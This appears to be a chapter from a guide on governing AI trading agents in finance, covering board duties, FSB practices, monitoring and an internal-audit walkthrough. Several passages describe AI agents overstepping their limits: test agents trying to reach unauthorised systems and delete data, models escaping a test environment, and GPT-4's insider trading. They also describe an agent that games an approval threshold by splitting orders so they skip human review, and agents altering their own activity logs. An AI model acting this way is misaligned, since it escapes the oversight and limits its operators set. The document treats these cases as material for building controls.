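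For systems built on language models, they also recommend a kill switch triggered by low confidence. They would measure confidence from the model's internal calculations before it writes an answer, because the confidence it states is less reliable. Unlike the drift monitor, this requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse.

### Two layers of monitoring inside the firm

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a broader monitoring system and would have the firm run two of its layers. In the first, small modules beside each model check its behaviour and enforce limits within milliseconds. In the second, firm-wide modules combine the readings and apply the firm's policies to every model, including those from suppliers. When a law changed, the firm could replace a module without altering the model. It could also require human approval in riskier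 conditions.

The second layer can find changes that are too small to notice in one model. Suppose each of five models becomes more sensitive to costs by two standard deviations, half the alarm threshold. If the noise in their readings is unrelated, the average of the five is about 4.5 of its own standard deviations above normal. If the models trade in the same market, they will share some of the noise and the evidence will be weaker, but the firm would still have reason to look for a common cause, such as a new data supplier.

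Kurshan and colleagues allow the modules to be anything from fixed rules to AI agents. Using an agent to block orders would put AI inside the control layer. The FMSB says this would change its view that existing controls are adequate. A firm can adopt the two layers and still keep AI out of the control layer if ordinary software enforces the limits and any AI modules only raise alerts. Kurshan and colleagues also want the modules to be independent and varied, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't control the rest.

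## What boards and internal auditors ask about AI systems

A warning about an AI system is useful only if it reaches somebody with the authority to act on it. For the largest risks, that means the directors. The law requires directors to make sure such warnings can reach them, but it rarely punishes them for doing this badly.

### What the law asks of directors

The leading cases come from Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court approved a settlement and said directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they set one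 up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what a complete failure of board oversight might look like. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report on food safety, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court let the case proceed anyway, because safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

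Such claims seldom succeed. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were not doing their job, so an honest attempt at a reporting system is usually a good defence even if the system works poorly. The *Caremark* opinion called this kind of claim possibly "the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Directors are even harder to sue over trading losses. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because the duty to monitor doesn't make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. A board whose AI strategy loses $200 million on lawful trades therefore probably faces little risk of liability under *Caremark*. The risk would be greater if the system had manipulated the market and the board had never set up a way to learn whether the system was obeying the law.

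Since a 2023 decision about McDonald's, senior officers of Delaware companies have had a duty of oversight similar to that of directors, but limited to their own areas. This could matter to a finance director who withholds a warning from the board. The company has less protection than its directors. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot.

### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

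Financial supervisors expect more than the courts do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026. Four of the draft's twelve practices concern governance of the whole firm, including the board's role in deciding how much AI risk to accept. The other eight cover individual uses of AI, including initial risk assessment, human oversight, security and outside suppliers.

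The draft proposed limits on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain amounts, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). It also suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that the FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB also dropped the comparison with employees and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

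An employee who may pay up to $50,000 without approval usually understands that ten payments of $49,000 to the same supplier defeat the purpose of the limit. An agent may treat them as ten permitted payments. Its abilities can also change faster than a person's. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that this can happen when an agent gains new tools or receives new prompts. An approval should therefore cover a particular set of tools and instructions, and lapse when either changes.

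In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer tested its own agents. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), testers could manipulate the agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer learned this before the agents could do any harm, which is a good argument for testing an agent's boundaries as well as writing them down.

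The FSB's draft practices are voluntary, and smaller firms may apply only the relevant ones. The law firm Skadden still expects the draft to influence supervisors, and advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). The FSB leaves each firm to choose the amount above which a person must approve a transaction, a choice that depends on how many approvals people can handle.

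### How many actions a person can approve

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the European Central Bank's annual forum that firms probably can't count on a person to approve everything an AI agent does, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She said that firms currently use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

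Human reviewers can cover much of the money an AI system trades by checking only its largest orders. Suppose a firm's agent sends 1,200 share orders a day, worth $24 million in total. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 60 hours. But 60 of the orders are for more than $150,000 each and total $12 million. Reviewing only those takes three hours and covers half the money. Automatic limits have to cover the other 1,140 orders.

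Walker and Fallon Smith, an internal audit professional and the founder of an AI firm, suggest that boards ask how many decisions an AI system makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are too many to review. On a volatile day, for example, the agent might send 400 orders above $150,000, which would take 20 hours to review. It is safe to make unreviewed orders wait or to stop the agent. If the software instead approves an order after ten minutes without a reply, orders will go through without human approval on the busiest days.

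A person who approves every order may have stopped reading them, as Citigroup's traders did with their warnings. The firm can test this by adding a few obviously wrong orders to the queue, with a separate block to keep them from reaching the market. If the reviewer approves most of them, the approval step is only delaying trades.

The Bank of England is also considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. It is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. A market-wide switch would do little for a firm whose own agent went wrong on an ordinary day. In a crash, the switch could leave the firm holding shares it could not sell, so directors would need to know how long the firm could survive without trading.

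### American questions and tighter limits at banks

American supervisors have started asking banks about AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had asked what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves agents' actions, and whether banks can trace and audit agents' decisions. The agencies also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and how the bank can shut it down.

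The account relies on unnamed people, who said the agencies were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do. The agencies declined to comment. The questions centred on agents used in cybersecurity, but nearly all of them apply equally to agents that trade.

In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. No bank had suffered such an incident, but in November the Hindustan Times reported that several large and mid-sized American banks had responded by setting up teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses.

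The banks then limited how long their agents can keep working and which systems they can enter. They moved passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. They were also looking for ways to detect an agent using an employee's login, and reviewing their kill switches. Because stopping an agent can interrupt its work, they tested backup processes for lending and fraud detection.

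These reports also come from unnamed sources, some at banks that want to appear careful. But the measures are specific, and match the supervisors' questions closely enough that supervisory pressure may have contributed. One source said banks were treating agents more like employees, a month after the FSB dropped that comparison. The two positions are compatible, since a bank can give an agent its own login and permissions, as it would an employee, without relying on the agent's judgement.

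In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, guidance under which American banks should have a model's design checked by people who did not build it, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual results. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A VaR model fits this definition easily, unlike an agent that reads emails and sends payments. Aldridge and Krawciw also object that the guidance assumes a validated model will behave consistently until the next review, which a frequently retrained model may not do.

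The agencies appear to have replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank should confirm this in the agencies' own text before relying on it. Agents would still be supervised, as the October questions show, but banks would have no agreed standard for validating them. A bank could apply SR 11-7's principles and add tests of what an agent does with its tools.

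### How many firms have a policy

Aldridge and Krawciw examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest American money managers. Seventy-five disclosed some use of AI, but only 24 of those (32%) also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some of the other 51 may have a policy they did not mention, so the true share could be higher. A disclosed policy may also have little effect in practice.

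Aldridge and Krawciw's other figure, from a LinkedIn poll in May 2026, is much weaker evidence. In the poll, 88% of the finance professionals who replied said they had no working governance framework for AI agents. The respondents chose to take part, and several may work for the same firm, so the result doesn't mean that 88% of firms lack a framework. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the true share is probably higher, because people who answer such polls tend to pay attention to AI. But people unhappy with their firm's controls may also be more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure.

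Other surveys suggest that the use of AI has outpaced understanding of it. Walker and Fallon Smith cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used, and a Deloitte study in which 66% of directors reported limited or no knowledge of AI. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how well any control works, which can only be established by testing it.

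### An internal audit of one strategy

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has a framework for auditing AI, updated in 2024, which covers governance, management and internal audit. COSO, a group of accounting and audit bodies that includes the IIA, publishes an internal control framework that many companies use. The five components of the 2013 version of that framework are the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Both frameworks help auditors decide what to cover, but auditors still have to design tests for each system.

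Suppose internal audit examines the agent that sends 1,200 orders a day. The board has capped its positions at $80 million, counting both shares it owns and shares it has sold short.

The auditor starts with the firm's inventory of AI systems. To find any systems missing from it, the auditor also asks the firm's brokers for every account and access key in the firm's name. The inventory lists four trading systems, but the brokers report five keys. The fifth key belongs to a trial that ended in January, and the trial's account still holds $5 million of shares.

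The auditor next checks the agent's authority by tracing each permission from the board's decision to the software setting. For example, the minutes might allow the agent to trade listed shares, but the order system also lets it buy options because somebody copied the settings from another desk. Even if the agent has never bought an option, nothing prevents it from doing so. The auditor also asks who approved the agent's goal. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the goal deserves the same review as any risk policy, and GPT-4's insider trading under pressure supports their argument.

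To check access rights, the auditor gets a list of every person and program that can change the agent's instructions, limits or logs. The auditor then asks the technology staff to try forbidden changes in a test copy of the system, such as using the agent's login to raise a limit or delete a log entry. Each attempt should fail and leave a record. The auditor also looks for orders placed under employees' names while they were on holiday, which could mean that the agent has been using their logins.

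Change records need a similar comparison. If the auditor starts with the approval forms, every change will appear to have been approved. An auditor who starts with the live system's version history finds 14 changes in six months, only 12 of which have approvals. One of the other two was a programmer's correction to a screen label. The other was an update by the language model's supplier, which the firm had neither requested nor tested. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that such an update can alter a strategy's returns without triggering any of the firm's alerts. The firm needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates and, if possible, lets the firm keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

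The auditor then samples trades from the broker's records, so that the agent can't leave any out, and follows each one from the decision to the accounts.

| Stage | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Log kept by ordinary software | The agent proposes buying 3,600 shares at up to $41.00 |
| Limit check | Pre-trade control | The order is worth at most $147,600, so it needs no human approval |
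| Trade | Broker's confirmation | 3,600 shares bought at $40.90, for $147,240 |
| Holding | Custodian's statement for the next day | 3,600 more shares than before |
| Accounts | The firm's ledger | A cost of $147,240, plus fees |

The records all match, but the auditor notices that the order was close to the $150,000 approval threshold. Over six months the agent sent 310 orders worth $140,000–150,000 and only 22 worth $150,000–160,000. It may have learned that larger orders wait for approval and get worse prices. The agent broke no rule, but many orders that the board expected a person to approve went through without approval. The firm could fix this by applying the threshold to the total value of each day's orders in a company's shares.

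A random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. The agent sent about 150,000 orders in six months. If 60 randomly chosen orders contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 7,300 orders, or roughly 5%, were wrong. If 150 orders were wrong, the sample would have only a 6% chance of including any of them. Software should therefore match every order with the broker's records. The auditor can test that software and use the sample to look for problems the software would miss, such as the bunching below $150,000.

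The auditor tests the kill switch by watching staff use it on a quiet day, when the agent has only small orders in the market at prices unlikely to trade. The agent stops sending orders within two seconds, but nine orders already at the exchange stay open for four minutes, until an employee cancels them by hand. The auditor also checks whether any programs the agent had started kept running, who can use the switch when the usual person is away, and how the firm would manage the shares it still holds. The European Central Bank wants banks to be able to restart systems in a controlled way, according to Khaleej Times.

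Finally, the auditor recalculates the figures in the last board report from the original data. The report gave the firm's holdings as $61 million, but the custodian's records show $66 million. The report left out the $5 million in the forgotten trial account. Both figures are below the $80 million limit, so no alert would have revealed the mistake.

The auditor's report should state these amounts and say who must fix each problem and by what date. JPMorgan's internal auditors found a weakness in March 2012 but said only that the process needed improvement. To stay independent, auditors should leave the choice of new thresholds to management.

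### A one-page report for the board

The FCA found that some boards received no information about the algorithms their firms had deployed, so the page should start by naming the system, its purpose and its owner. The rest can be a table like this one, which uses the audit's findings.

| Measure | Latest figure | Tell the head of risk the same day | Tell the board within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total holdings, owned and sold short | $66 million | Above $72 million | Above $80 million |
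| Loss since the start of the quarter | $0.8 million | Above $2 million | Above $4 million |
| Loss in the worst stress test | $7 million | Above $8 million | Above $10 million |
| Daily unexplained profits and losses, added without offsetting | $0.4 million | Above $0.5 million | Above $1 million |
| Holdings missing from the firm's records | $5 million | Any | Above $2 million |
| Changes without approval | 2 | Any | Any that could affect orders |
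| Large orders that skipped human approval | 0 | Any | Any above $1 million |
| Time to cancel every order in the last kill-switch test | 4 minutes | Above 30 seconds | Above 2 minutes, or no test for six months |

The lines on the missing holdings, the supplier's update and the kill switch have crossed the board's threshold. For each, management should add a sentence or two on what happened, who will fix it and by when, and whether the agent should keep trading in the meantime. The fourth line comes from profit attribution. An investment firm subject to RTS 6 could also add any gaps found in its yearly self-assessment.

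The seventh line is misleadingly reassuring. No large order skipped approval, but hundreds stayed just below the amount that required it. A director could discover this by asking how the orders near the threshold are distributed. Walker and Fallon Smith recommend asking when a measure last showed a problem and how the firm found out. Here, internal audit found all three problems, which is probably more worrying than the $5 million because the firm's own daily checks should have caught each one.

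The board or its risk committee should approve the thresholds in the last column. Managers may have good reasons to raise a threshold in a volatile market, but any increase should expire on a set date and appear in the next report. The head of internal audit also needs to be able to contact the chair of the audit committee without asking management first.

### When more reporting buries directors

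Directors already receive long packs of papers, and adding a page for every AI system could make them more likely to miss important pages. Alerts can have the same effect. If each of the eight measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, and the alarms are independent, the board will receive at least one false alarm in 34% of months. Stricter thresholds that reduce the chance to 1% per measure would lower this to 8%. But a firm with 20 such strategies has 160 measures, so even at 1% each, its board would receive at least one false alarm in 80% of months.

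A large firm should therefore send the page for each strategy to the risk committee, and report to the full board only the serious breaches and the total the strategies could lose together. The firm should calculate that total as if all the strategies lost money at the same time, since several may depend on the same supplier or make similar trades.

If the page reports only breaches, a month without any may mean that the strategies stayed within their limits or that a monitor stopped working. The page should therefore also show when staff last tested each monitor and how many alerts went to the head of risk. If there are no such alerts for a year, directors should ask whether the lower thresholds are too high.

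Directors may also have a selfish reason to want less information, because a director who ignores a clear warning is in a weaker legal position than one who never received it. *Marchand* limits this advantage, because a board can face a claim just for arranging to hear nothing about a central risk.

Directors at both Blue Bell and JPMorgan lacked warnings that managers already had, so shorter papers alone would not have helped. Before its next meeting, a board can test its papers by asking one director to find in them how much the AI system could lose and who can stop it immediately. If the director can't find both answers within a few minutes, the papers need rewriting, even if they are complete.
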